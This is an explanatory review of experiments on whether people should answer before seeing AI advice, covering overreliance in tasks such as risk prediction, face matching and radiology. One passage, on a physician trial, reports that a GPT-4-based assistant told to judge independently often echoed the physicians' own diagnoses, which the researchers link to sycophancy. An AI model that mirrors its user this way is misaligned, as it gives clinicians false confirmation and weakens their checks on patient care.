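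Giving the second estimate a weight of only one third loses part of this benefit. When the two estimates are on opposite sides of the truth, the result is wrong by about 7 instead of 0, which raises the overall error to about 13. That is worse than the 10 from equal weights but much better than the 20 from one estimate alone, which fits Yaniv's finding that people gain a lot from advice even when they underweight it. Equal weights are best here only because the two people are equally accurate, which may not be true of a person and an AI.

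In Yaniv's third study, the advice was each person's own estimate with some years added or subtracted. Because the advice wasn't independent of that estimate, it carried over the person's original error. The average error fell only from 66 years to 63, a change that could be due to chance.

Independence also makes agreement more informative. Suppose a radiologist and an AI are each right on 80% of yes-or-no findings and their errors are independent. They will both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or about 94%. If the radiologist copies the AI, they will always agree but be right only 80% of the time. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) applies the same idea of cancelling errors to panels of AI advisers. In practice, a radiologist and an AI may both struggle with the same blurred image, so their errors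 won't be fully independent even if she judges first.

Judging first keeps a person's estimate independent of the advice, but the advice also needs to be independent of that estimate. Reif, Larrick and Soll (2024), in *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice*, found that people who tell an adviser their own estimate gain less from averaging the two estimates, because both then share errors. The same researchers argue in *What's Accessible Is Expressible* (2025) that people who think carefully about a decision before seeking advice are more likely to share their conclusion. Software that analyses only a patient's X-ray avoids this problem, but a chatbot that reads the user's answer before giving its own might not.

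### Better answers without learning

None of these mechanisms requires people to learn anything about the subject. Yaniv's students never saw the correct dates, yet their final answers were about 20% more accurate than their first ones. In memory experiments, by contrast, guessing helped only when people saw the right answer afterwards. A radiologist who judges first could therefore make a better decision about one dog but be no better at reading the next X-ray without the AI.

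People can learn about the adviser, however. In Yaniv and Kleinberger's experiments, participants quickly formed an opinion of how good an adviser was, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. But the participants saw the correct answer after each question. A radiologist who rarely finds out whether the dog's heart was enlarged has much less evidence for deciding how far to trust the AI.

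## Does judging first stop people from following wrong AI advice?

Judging first doesn't reliably stop people from following wrong AI advice. In the best-known experiment, people caught more of an AI's mistakes when the screen made them think before taking its advice, but they still did worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. In later experiments, people who had already answered correctly often gave up their answer after seeing wrong advice. Judging first also does little about mistakes a person and an AI both make.

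### Predicting risk

For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked people recruited online to make predictions with help from a computer model. Some predictions were about loan applicants, and others were about whether criminal defendants would miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. They built the model for defendants from the records of 47,141 Americans, about 30% of whom had done one or both.

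*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that people made the most accurate predictions about defendants when they first gave their own estimate, from 0 to 100, and then revised it after seeing the model's. Almost every way of presenting the model's prediction made people more accurate than they were without it.

But no matter how the model's prediction was presented, people couldn't judge its accuracy or their own, and they didn't rely on it more when it was more accurate. They also responded to it in racially biased ways. So judging first seems to have improved the predictions without helping people see when to trust the model. Averaging could explain this, since combining two estimates can cancel out some of the error even when people don't know which is better.

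Wrong risk predictions are also hard to identify. If a model estimates a 30% risk that a defendant will miss his court date, and he then misses it, 30% may still have been a good estimate. Counting how often people follow wrong advice is easier when each question has a right answer.

### The nutrition experiment

Buçinca and colleagues used questions of that kind. People looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate but a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten options. The results cover 199 people, after the researchers excluded 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate.

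The simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and suggested replacing the one with the second most. On a plate of rice, chicken and carrots, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the carrots. The screen also listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could see that the rice was missing, which is a more obvious clue than radiologists usually get.

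Each person used two of six designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. One design had no AI. Two showed the AI's advice and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when that confidence was low. The other three were the cognitive forcing designs: the 30-second wait, the request button and judging first.

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
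|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Right ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

When the AI was wrong, people were more than three times as likely to find the right ingredient with cognitive forcing as with ordinary explanations. They chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time instead of 64%. But people without AI found the right ingredient almost half the time, so wrong advice still made people much less accurate, even with cognitive forcing.

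Overall accuracy was about the same with both kinds of AI help. The advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a gain of 19 points on those should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, but it rose by only one. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and 67% with cognitive forcing. That drop may be chance, but we would expect it if cognitive forcing made people warier of good advice as well as bad. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) also found that designs with similar accuracy can lead to different kinds of error.

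The experiment is much weaker evidence about judging first than about cognitive forcing in general. The 27% combines all three forcing designs, and Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between them. But only about 44 people used each design, and each person saw three pieces of wrong advice with it, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference, in either direction, between judging first and a 30-second wait.

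### What users thought of cognitive forcing

After each set of questions, people rated four statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing | Difference between the two AI groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement." | – | 3.91 | 3.72 | Not significant |
| "I would like to use this system frequently." | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 | Not significant |
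| "I found this task difficult." | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 | Not significant |
| "The system was complex." | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 | Significant |

People found the forcing designs more complex, but there was no clear sign that they trusted or liked them less, or found the task harder. They preferred either kind of AI help to none. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly on any rating, so there is no evidence here that people disliked judging first more than the other two designs.

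The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence is mainly that higher ratings for trust and preference correlated with worse performance when the AI was wrong. But people who trust an AI are likely to follow it more whichever design they use, so these correlations don't show that a design has to be unpopular to reduce overreliance.

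Buçinca and colleagues also divided people by "need for cognition", or how much they enjoy demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy it more, and from 9% to 26% among the rest. Far fewer people chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement. That share rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, and only the first group's increase was significant.

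The researchers conclude that cognitive forcing helps people more if they already like to think hard. The evidence is thin, because both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient. Only the people who like to think hard rated the forcing designs significantly lower for trust (3.56 against 3.89) and preference (3.44 against 3.75).

### Wrong advice before or after a verdict

Agudo and colleagues studied the effect of judging first on its own. They based their experiments on RisCanvi, a system that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or change it, and they reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time.

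In the first experiment, 150 people from Spain read about three crimes. Each case came with seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

One group gave a verdict of high, medium or low probability of guilt, then saw the AI's rating and confirmed or changed it. The other group confirmed or changed the AI's rating first, then gave a verdict on a separate screen.

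In the third case, 66% of the judging-first group gave the right verdict before seeing the AI's rating, while 37% of the advice-first group gave the right verdict after seeing it. This gap is weak support for judging first, because the judging-first group had not yet seen the bad advice. After seeing it, only 43% of them settled on the right rating, compared with 34% of the advice-first group when they confirmed or changed the AI's rating. That difference could easily be chance.

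In the judging-first group, the number of people with the right answer fell from 49 to 32 out of 74. Only 10 ended up with the AI's rating, so the remaining 32 must have chosen "medium". Many seem to have treated the AI's rating as a reason for doubt and compromised, much as people do when they move part of the way towards an adviser's estimate. A radiologist who has to answer yes or no can't compromise like this, so it is hard to say what she would do.

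In the second experiment, wrong advice again pulled people's judgments towards it. The experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer evidence, and the AI was wrong in three of the cases. This time people gave their own verdicts on a scale from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average estimate of the probability of guilt was 18 among people who had not yet seen the wrong advice and 28 among those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 and 71.

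But judging first again did not protect people once they saw the advice. When they confirmed or changed the AI's ratings, 31% of the judging-first group got all three of these cases right, compared with 30% of the advice-first group.

Agudo and colleagues still recommend that people judge first, with the AI giving a second opinion and another person or a committee settling disagreements. Their results fit this proposal better than judging first alone, because when the AI was wrong, people's first verdicts were more accurate than their revised ones. If a radiologist enters "no" and then changes it to "yes", a colleague who can see both answers knows that the radiologist based the "no" on the X-ray alone.

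### Advice only after a disagreement

A decision aid can save people time by showing advice only when they disagree with the AI. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this and two other ways of delaying advice. People looked at pairs of photographs and decided whether both showed the same man, as a border guard does with a passport. The advice came from real face-recognition software that correctly judged 92.5% of the pairs.

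In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's answer immediately for half the pairs and had to request it for the rest. They requested it for only 27% of those. Having to request advice did not change their overall accuracy. They did slightly worse on pairs the AI got right, since they often missed good advice, and somewhat better on pairs it got wrong, though that improvement could be due to chance. When people asked for advice, they followed it more often than when it appeared automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

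In the next experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's answer, but for some pairs of faces they saw a similarity score only if they asked for it. They asked on 13% of those pairs, and when they did, they followed the AI less often than usual. They may have asked because they already doubted its answer. Overall accuracy again stayed about the same.

The researchers tested judging first in Experiment 2, their last. Each of 86 people judged 40 pairs of photographs without AI, 40 with the AI's answer beside them, and 40 by answering first. In the answer-first block, when a person's answer matched the AI's, they went straight to the next pair. Otherwise, they saw the AI's answer and decided again. Participants knew that the advice would appear only after a disagreement and that it could be wrong.

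| Share of all decisions | Advice from the start | Advice only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person's final answer wrong | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| AI wrong, person saw its answer and ended up with it | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| AI wrong, person had already made the same mistake and saw no advice | – | 1.92% |
| All wrong answers | 7.70% | 6.83% |

Both kinds of help made people more accurate than they were without AI, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. When people got advice only after a disagreement, they were right 93.2% of the time, slightly more often than the AI alone.

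People ended up with the AI's wrong answer more often when they judged first (2.82%) than when they didn't (2.12%). The measured overreliance rate for judging first was only 0.90%, but that leaves out people who made the same mistake as the AI on their own, because they never saw any advice. The 2.12% includes people who would have made the mistake without the AI, so the 2.82% adds them back to make the two rates comparable.

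In each block, the AI was wrong on three of the 40 pairs, or 258 times across all 86 people. In the judging-first block, people had already made the same mistake in 66 of these cases, and nothing prompted them to look again. In the other 192, they started with the right answer and then saw the AI's wrong one. They kept their answer 161 times and switched 31 times. That made 97 wrong answers in total, compared with 73 when people saw the advice from the start.

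Kokje and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but it comes from only nine pairs of faces. It is also unclear why people did better with advice from the start. Perhaps seeing a wrong answer beside the photographs made some people look more carefully.

People and the AI made some of the same mistakes partly because the same faces were hard for both. People's first answers were wrong for 26% of the pairs the AI got wrong, compared with 11% of the pairs it got right. Seeing the AI give the same answer would probably have made people more confident in these mistakes.

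When people and the AI agreed, though, they were usually right. In the judging-first block, people saw no advice for about 85% of the pairs, and about 98% of their answers to those pairs were right.

### Did judging first make people reject more good advice?

According to the abstract, delaying advice can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. The final answers in Experiment 2 show the opposite. People who judged first were wrong less often when the AI was right (4.01% of all decisions against 5.58%) and more often when it was wrong.

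The abstract makes more sense if we look only at the advice people saw. They rejected 41% of the correct advice when it appeared after a disagreement, but only about 6% when it appeared from the start. These percentages are hard to compare because people who see advice after a disagreement have already given a different answer, whereas most people who see correct advice from the start would have given that answer anyway. In the judging-first block, 89% of first answers matched the AI's when it was right. The abstract also covers the experiments in which people had to ask for help and often missed good advice because they didn't ask.

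When people's first answer differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's answer 59% of the time if it was right but only 16% of the time if it was wrong, so they could often tell good advice from bad. They were also more confident when they rejected bad advice than when they accepted good advice. We can't tell whether judging first gave them this ability, because Kokje and colleagues had no first answers from the people who saw advice from the start.

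### An AI that is always right

The clearest gain in accuracy comes from an experiment with no wrong advice. In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people in the UK two well-known puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the usual version of one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

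The other was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors. The host then opens another door with no prize behind it, and the contestant can keep the first door or switch. Switching doubles the chance of winning, though many people think it makes no difference.

People without AI got 33% of the answers right. Those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%, and those who first had a chance to answer alone got 67%. The last group got 38% right in the first round, so most of the improvement came in the second.

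This group also used ChatGPT about twice as much. Participants got its answers by clicking on prepared questions. This group clicked an average of 1.33 times across the two puzzles, compared with 0.63 times in the group that had ChatGPT from the start, where at least 15 of the 41 people never clicked. ChatGPT always gave the right answer, so people who consulted it more were likely to score higher.

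A first attempt may have made people doubt their answer and ask for help. If so, judging first reduced underreliance by encouraging people to use the AI more. Using it more could have done harm if the AI had often been wrong. Hussein Keke and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not examine overreliance.

Answering a second time may also have helped by itself. No group answered twice without AI, so we can't separate the benefit of another try from the benefit of ChatGPT's answer. With two puzzles, each person could score only 0%, 50% or 100%.

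The first answer was optional, but participants skipped it only once. That suggests people will often try first without being forced to, at least when they are paid to solve two short puzzles.

### Bad advice after an honest attempt

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) shows how often people can follow bad advice even after trying a problem themselves. The researchers gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o, and answered again. For the logic questions, the researchers chose advice that was wrong half the time.

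In the group that saw ordinary advice, people who disagreed with GPT-4o on a logic question switched to its answer 66% of the time when switching would help them and 56% of the time when it wouldn't. So although they had tried the questions first, they were only slightly more likely to accept good advice than bad.

With the jars, people moved at least a little towards unhelpful advice 85% of the time, and more than halfway towards it 61% of the time. Across all the groups, the average error was 46% of the true number before the advice and 47% afterwards.

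The 56% includes people who switched from one wrong answer to another. Bo and colleagues count this as overreliance because the advice didn't improve the answer, but it does less harm than giving up a right answer. Such switches were probably common, since only 36% of first answers to the logic questions were right. After the advice, 46% were right.

The payments may also have encouraged people to switch. Participants could earn one bonus for a correct first answer and another for a correct second answer. Someone who was unsure could raise their chance of earning at least one bonus by changing their answer.

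Other groups saw the advice in a form meant to make them more careful. One version added a reminder to verify the information. On the logic questions, people who saw it followed unhelpful advice 44% of the time, compared with 56% without it, and followed helpful advice slightly more often. The statistical evidence for this was weak, and the reminder did not clearly improve people's use of advice about the jars. Still, the result suggests that changing the advice itself may help people who have already made an attempt.

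Bo and colleagues made everyone answer first because they thought paid online participants would otherwise have little reason to engage with the questions. The experiment shows that a first attempt is not enough to prevent overreliance, but it can't show whether a first attempt reduces it, because no group went without one.

In a small experiment with economics students in Hanoi, judging first seemed to make students less accurate. The students answered one difficult English reading question, and a chatbot gave them a confident wrong answer. Of the 42 who answered before seeing the chatbot's answer, 21% ended up right, compared with 45% of the 49 who saw it from the start. The students who answered first were also more likely to choose the chatbot's answer after seeing it than before. This is weak evidence because the experiment used only one question, but answering first didn't protect these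 students from the wrong advice.

### Why do some people keep a right answer?

Part of the explanation may be how well people can do the task. In the face-matching experiment, about 88% of first answers were right, and people who answered correctly and then saw wrong advice kept their answer 84% of the time. The logic questions were much harder, and people often followed unhelpful advice. Someone who has guessed has little reason to prefer her answer to the AI's. An experienced radiologist may have better reasons to trust her own judgment, so experiments with clinicians are a more direct guide to how she would respond.

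Ability can't be the whole explanation, though. Agudo and colleagues deliberately made the evidence clear in their second experiment, yet only about three in ten people correctly judged all three cases in which the AI's advice was wrong.

The experiments also measured different things, so their results are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Design | How often the AI was right | Main result |
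|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | Risk predictions with several ways of presenting a model's estimate | No single figure, because the model gave probabilities | Judging first gave the most accurate predictions about defendants, but people couldn't tell when to trust the model |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Three forcing designs, including judging first, compared with immediate advice and explanations | 75% | When the AI was wrong, 27% found the right ingredient with forcing and 8% without; overall accuracy was similar |
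| Agudo and colleagues, first experiment | Judging first compared with advice first | Two cases in three | After wrong advice, 43% were right with judging first and 34% with advice first; the difference could be chance |
| Agudo and colleagues, second experiment | Judging first compared with advice first | Six cases in nine | 31% and 30% were right in all three cases with wrong advice |
| Kokje and colleagues, Experiment 2 | Judging first, with advice only after a disagreement, compared with advice from the start | 92.5% | People made the AI's mistakes in 2.8% of decisions with judging first and 2.1% with advice from the start; overall accuracy was similar |
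| Hussein Keke and colleagues | An optional first answer compared with ChatGPT from the start | 100% | 67% and 49% of answers were right; there was no wrong advice to resist |
| Bo and colleagues | Everyone judged first | 50% on the logic questions | With ordinary advice, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 56% of the time when this didn't help; there was no advice-first group |

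## What happens when doctors and radiologists judge before the AI?

Doctors and radiologists who judge first often keep their answer when the AI disagrees. In most experiments, their final decisions were about as accurate as those of clinicians who saw the advice from the start. One study of physicians found judging first was better, while a randomised trial found it was worse for part of the task. Most of these experiments involved too few clinicians to settle whether judging first helps.

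### Nineteen veterinary radiologists

In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, 11 radiologists saw the AI's findings from the start and 8 made their own judgments before seeing them. Final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. The gap is small partly because only 7% of the findings were present, so most answers were an easy "no". When the AI flagged a finding as present, radiologists reported it 71% of the time if they had seen the AI's findings from the start and 65% if they had judged first.

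Radiologists were 91% accurate when they saw the AI's advice first and 90% accurate when they judged first, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are below the 93% a radiologist would have scored by leaving every answer on "no", and the AI alone scored 94%. Of the findings that were present, radiologists missed 16% when they saw the advice first and 17% when they judged first.

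The radiologists who judged first made little use of the AI's advice. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing it, or about 5% of the answers where they had disagreed with the AI. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they removed one that it hadn't flagged.

The researchers also looked separately at right and wrong advice, using the findings on which they expected experts to agree most.

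| Radiologists' accuracy | Advice first | Judging first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

We would expect this pattern if judging first simply made radiologists follow the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. But both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Judging first did not take longer, as radiologists in both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image. When radiologists reported a finding that the AI hadn't flagged, those who saw its advice first asked for a second opinion from a colleague 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who judged first. Seeing the advice early may have made them treat disagreement with the AI as a reason for doubt.

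### The jump at 60%

The clearest sign of anchoring comes from how the AI flagged findings. It gave each one a likelihood, and a red triangle appeared if that was 60% or higher. Findings rated 59% and 61% should look much alike, so a radiologist who relies on the image or the number should report them about equally often. If she reports the flagged one much more often, the triangle is probably the reason.

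| AI's estimate | Red triangle | Reported with advice first | Reported with judging first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | No | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | Yes | 48% | 40% |

Using all the findings, Fogliato and colleagues estimated a jump of 24 percentage points at the 60% threshold when radiologists saw the advice first and 11 points when they judged first. The radiologists who judged first rarely changed an answer after seeing a triangle, so much of the 11-point jump probably reflects real differences between the findings on either side of the threshold. The 13-point difference between the two jumps is a better estimate of the effect of seeing the triangle early.

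The developers chose the 60% threshold, and a different one would probably have changed some of the diagnoses. The effect came mainly from less urgent findings. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists reported it 76% of the time if they saw the advice first and 65% if they judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Radiologists may have looked harder when a mistake could be fatal, but the researchers decided on this comparison after seeing their main results, so it needs repeating.

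### Physicians and a chatbot

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they listed possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and suggested next steps.

The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. In one group, 27 physicians could use its analysis from the start. In the other, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and decided whether to revise their answers. The AI could show both groups a table comparing its diagnoses with theirs.

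| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 75% |
| Judging first | 82% |
| Advice first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who judged first, so it is the baseline for how much they improved after seeing the AI's analysis. The three-point difference between the two orders could be chance, since the plausible range runs from about 2 points in favour of judging first to 8 in favour of advice first. The researchers planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

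On the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 percentage points higher. These parts were worth 4 of the 19 points for each case, so the advantage was about a third of a point. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.026), but it is less certain than the p-value suggests because the test treated the cases as independent even though each physician answered several.

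Physicians assigned to see the advice first took an average of 631 seconds per case, and those assigned to judge first took 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians assigned to judge first did not follow the instructions on every case, and some pasted in the case without their own answers. The main analysis included these six because dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Without them, the average for judging first rose to 723 seconds, and the difference became statistically significant.

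The paper reports that the AI alone scored 87% in the results and 90% in the abstract. The first figure is the mean, and the second appears to be the median of 89.5%, rounded up. The physicians' scores in the table are also means, so 87% is the fairer comparison. Physicians who saw the AI's advice first came within two points of that. Some may have scored that high largely by adopting the AI's answers, but the trial did not compare the two orders on cases where the AI was wrong.

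### When the AI has seen the doctor's answer

The chatbot was instructed to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers. But when physicians judged first, they pasted their answers in with the case, and the researchers noticed that the AI's "independent" analysis often resembled those answers.

To check, they took 29 cases from each group, covering two of the six patients, and counted how often the AI's list of diagnoses included all three that a physician had given. It did so in 48% of cases when the AI had received the physician's answers, but in only 3% when it had analysed the same patients without seeing any answers. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

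The AI's agreement with the physician became less informative, because it may have copied the physician's diagnoses. Its advice did not necessarily get worse. The researchers had asked it for five diagnoses, so it could repeat all three of the physician's and still add two of its own.

Everett and colleagues connect this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Developers train many models on people's ratings of their answers, and people may give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

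The AI's opinion is independent only if the software gets it before the AI sees the doctor's. The software could send the AI only the case, hide the AI's answer until the doctor has recorded her own, and then compare the two in a separate step. The case would have to leave out her opinion, because a note in the patient's record saying "probably pneumonia" could also influence the AI. The physicians who broke the trial's rules by pasting in only the case had, in effect, got a more independent opinion from the AI.

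### Prostate scans

In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked eight radiologists to look for prostate cancer on MRI scans and checked their answers against biopsy results. The radiologists first judged 75 cases alone, then saw the AI's answer for each one and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 66.2%, while the AI alone scored 69.3%.

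The radiologists disagreed with the AI 181 times and switched to its answer 37 times (about 20%). They were right 78% of the time when they switched, but only 44% of the time when they kept their own answer.

Each answer was either "cancer" or "no cancer", so in every disagreement either the radiologist or the AI was right. The radiologists switched to the AI's answer in 27% of the 109 disagreements where it was right and 11% of the 72 where it was wrong. They could tell right advice from wrong to some extent, but they still rejected nearly three quarters of the right advice.

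At least a month later, the same radiologists read 100 cases with the AI's answer visible from the start. On the 50 cases repeated from the earlier session, they scored 65.7% when they judged first and 64.7% when they saw the advice first. The median time fell from 145 seconds to 116.

The sessions differed in more than the order. By the later session, each radiologist had seen how accurate she and the AI had been in the earlier one, and she had also had more practice. Either difference could have hidden an effect of the order or made the later session faster. The study by Chen and colleagues is therefore much better evidence that radiologists hold on to their first answers than that the order doesn't affect accuracy.

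### A result in favour of judging first

Yin, Ngiam and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*. They asked physicians to think aloud while making diagnoses. Some received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis, some with the clinical information, and some had no AI. The physicians who judged first did best, and those without AI did worst.

Those who judged first were also better at telling right advice from wrong, and they benefited more from good advice that contradicted their first diagnosis. They had worked through the clinical information more thoroughly and thought more actively about the AI's reasoning. We would expect this if a first attempt prepares people to evaluate advice, as it is supposed to prepare students for a lesson.

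The veterinary radiologists may have gained less because their AI gave only a likelihood and a flag, without reasons. But that can't explain the randomised trial, where the AI gave reasons and judging first still showed no advantage. In the experiment, thinking aloud may have led physicians to put more thought into their first diagnosis than they would have at work. Everyone did it, though, so it can't by itself explain the difference between the groups.

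### Small groups and prepared cases

The 10,560 answers in the veterinary study came from only eight radiologists, so one who ignored the AI completely would account for an eighth of them. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that they had only about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement with the AI. Small studies can still reveal large effects, such as how rarely radiologists change their first answers. But they can't rule out a difference of two or three points in accuracy, which would matter a great deal in a hospital that treats thousands of patients.

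Written cases have a different weakness, because someone has already collected the relevant facts. In a clinic, a doctor's first idea affects what she asks the patient and which tests she orders. AI advice at that stage could help her or mislead her in ways that a written case can't show. Written cases may also favour language models, which have learned from many similar texts. Everett and colleagues describe their trial as exploratory.

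Disease is also much more common in most experiments than in screening. About 31% of the first 75 prostate cases were cancer, while breast screening finds cancer in roughly 6 women per 1,000. A radiologist who sees mostly false alarms in screening may learn to dismiss the AI's warnings, including the correct ones.

### Reading order in screening

Seeing advice before judging can strongly affect how radiologists read mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists received a suggested category for each mammogram, supposedly from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. None of the radiologists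 judged before seeing the suggestion, so we can't tell from this experiment whether doing so would have protected them.

Many approved AI products already show their results only after the radiologist has read the images, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*. But few screening studies compare this with showing the results from the start. For lung scans, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* found that radiologists detected more nodules with AI, both in studies where they judged first and in studies where they saw the AI's marks from the start. Reading with AI took 78 seconds longer when they judged first and 11 seconds less when they saw the marks from the start, but both differences could be due to chance, and they come from different studies with different software and scans.

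The largest study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), followed 461,818 women in Germany and used both orders. The AI tagged some mammograms as normal before the radiologist opened them. When the AI rated a mammogram as highly suspicious, the software showed nothing unless the radiologist judged the mammogram unsuspicious. It then displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider.

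Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077 (48%), and 204 of the women concerned turned out to have cancer. They changed their minds far more often than the radiologists reading dog X-rays or prostate scans. The alerts covered only the most suspicious images, and accepting one meant discussing the case with colleagues, a much smaller step than changing a final diagnosis. The alerts also can't lead a radiologist to drop a correct suspicion, because they appear only when she has found nothing.

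With the AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and they did not call back more women for further tests. But they chose when to use the AI, so the two groups of women may have differed in other ways. The study also can't show how much the delayed alerts contributed.

The "normal" tags may have made radiologists less watchful. Radiologists found 20 cancers among about 155,000 mammograms tagged "normal" when at least one of the two readers used the AI, and 25 among about 107,000 when neither did. The cancer counts are small, though, and radiologists may have chosen to use the AI on easier cases.

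*Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) describes another study in which an AI checked mammograms after two radiologists had agreed that nothing was wrong. This extra check found between 0.7 and 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, with few additional recalls. The result shows that adding an AI after people have judged can help, but this study also didn't compare that order with showing the AI's advice first.

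Knowing where advice comes from may also help radiologists judge it. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, gave four radiologists mammograms that either an AI or another radiologist had already marked. They corrected 19.1% of the errors when they knew the source of the marks and 13.6% when they didn't. They always saw the marks before judging, so the experiment did not test the timing of the advice.

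Fully independent readings can also lose much of their value when people compare them. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced the second human reader with an AI on past mammograms from 50,000 women in London. Pairs of specialists then made the final decision on cases that needed review, mostly those where the two readers disagreed.

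Some of the women had cancers that doctors did not find until the next screening, about three years later. The first human reader or the AI had flagged 34% of these on the earlier mammograms, while two human readers had flagged 13%. After the specialists' review, the figures were 8% and 6%. The review also removed many false alarms, but across all types of cancer, the specialists overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had been right to recall the woman. In 36 of the 84 such cases where the researchers knew the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place, so specialists who checked its mark would not have found the cancer there.

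## Is judging first worth it when the AI is more accurate than the person?

If the only goal is to get the current case right, judging first becomes harder to justify as AI improves. People who have already answered often reject advice that contradicts them, and more of that advice is right when the AI is better. The stronger reasons to ask for a first answer are that it can show that an AI has started to fail and that it records what a responsible person thought.

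### The arithmetic of switching

When a person and an AI disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them must be right. If people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, advice can change their accuracy in only two ways:

final accuracy = unaided accuracy
+ (share of cases where only the AI is right × how often people then switch)
− (share of cases where only the person is right × how often people then switch)

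Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, estimated these quantities from ten sets of decisions. The AI alone was right in 21% of cases, and people switched to its answer in 34% of these. The person alone was right in 13%, and people gave up their correct answer in 20% of these. Advice therefore raised accuracy by 0.21 × 34 = 7.1 percentage points and lowered it by 0.13 × 20 = 2.6, a net gain of about 4.5 points. Always siding with the AI would have gained 21 − 13 = 8 points.

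These are rounded averages over very different tasks, so the 4.5 is only a rough guide. The paper's separate estimates for right and wrong advice imply a gain closer to 3 points.

By this formula, a design that makes people warier of the AI's advice has to be selective to avoid lowering accuracy. With these shares, lowering both switching rates by ten points would lose 2.1 points of accuracy from fewer switches to right answers and gain only 1.3 from fewer switches to wrong ones. To break even, the design would have to lower the rate of switching to wrong answers by about 1.6 points for every point it lowers the rate of switching to right ones.

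### Letting a second person decide

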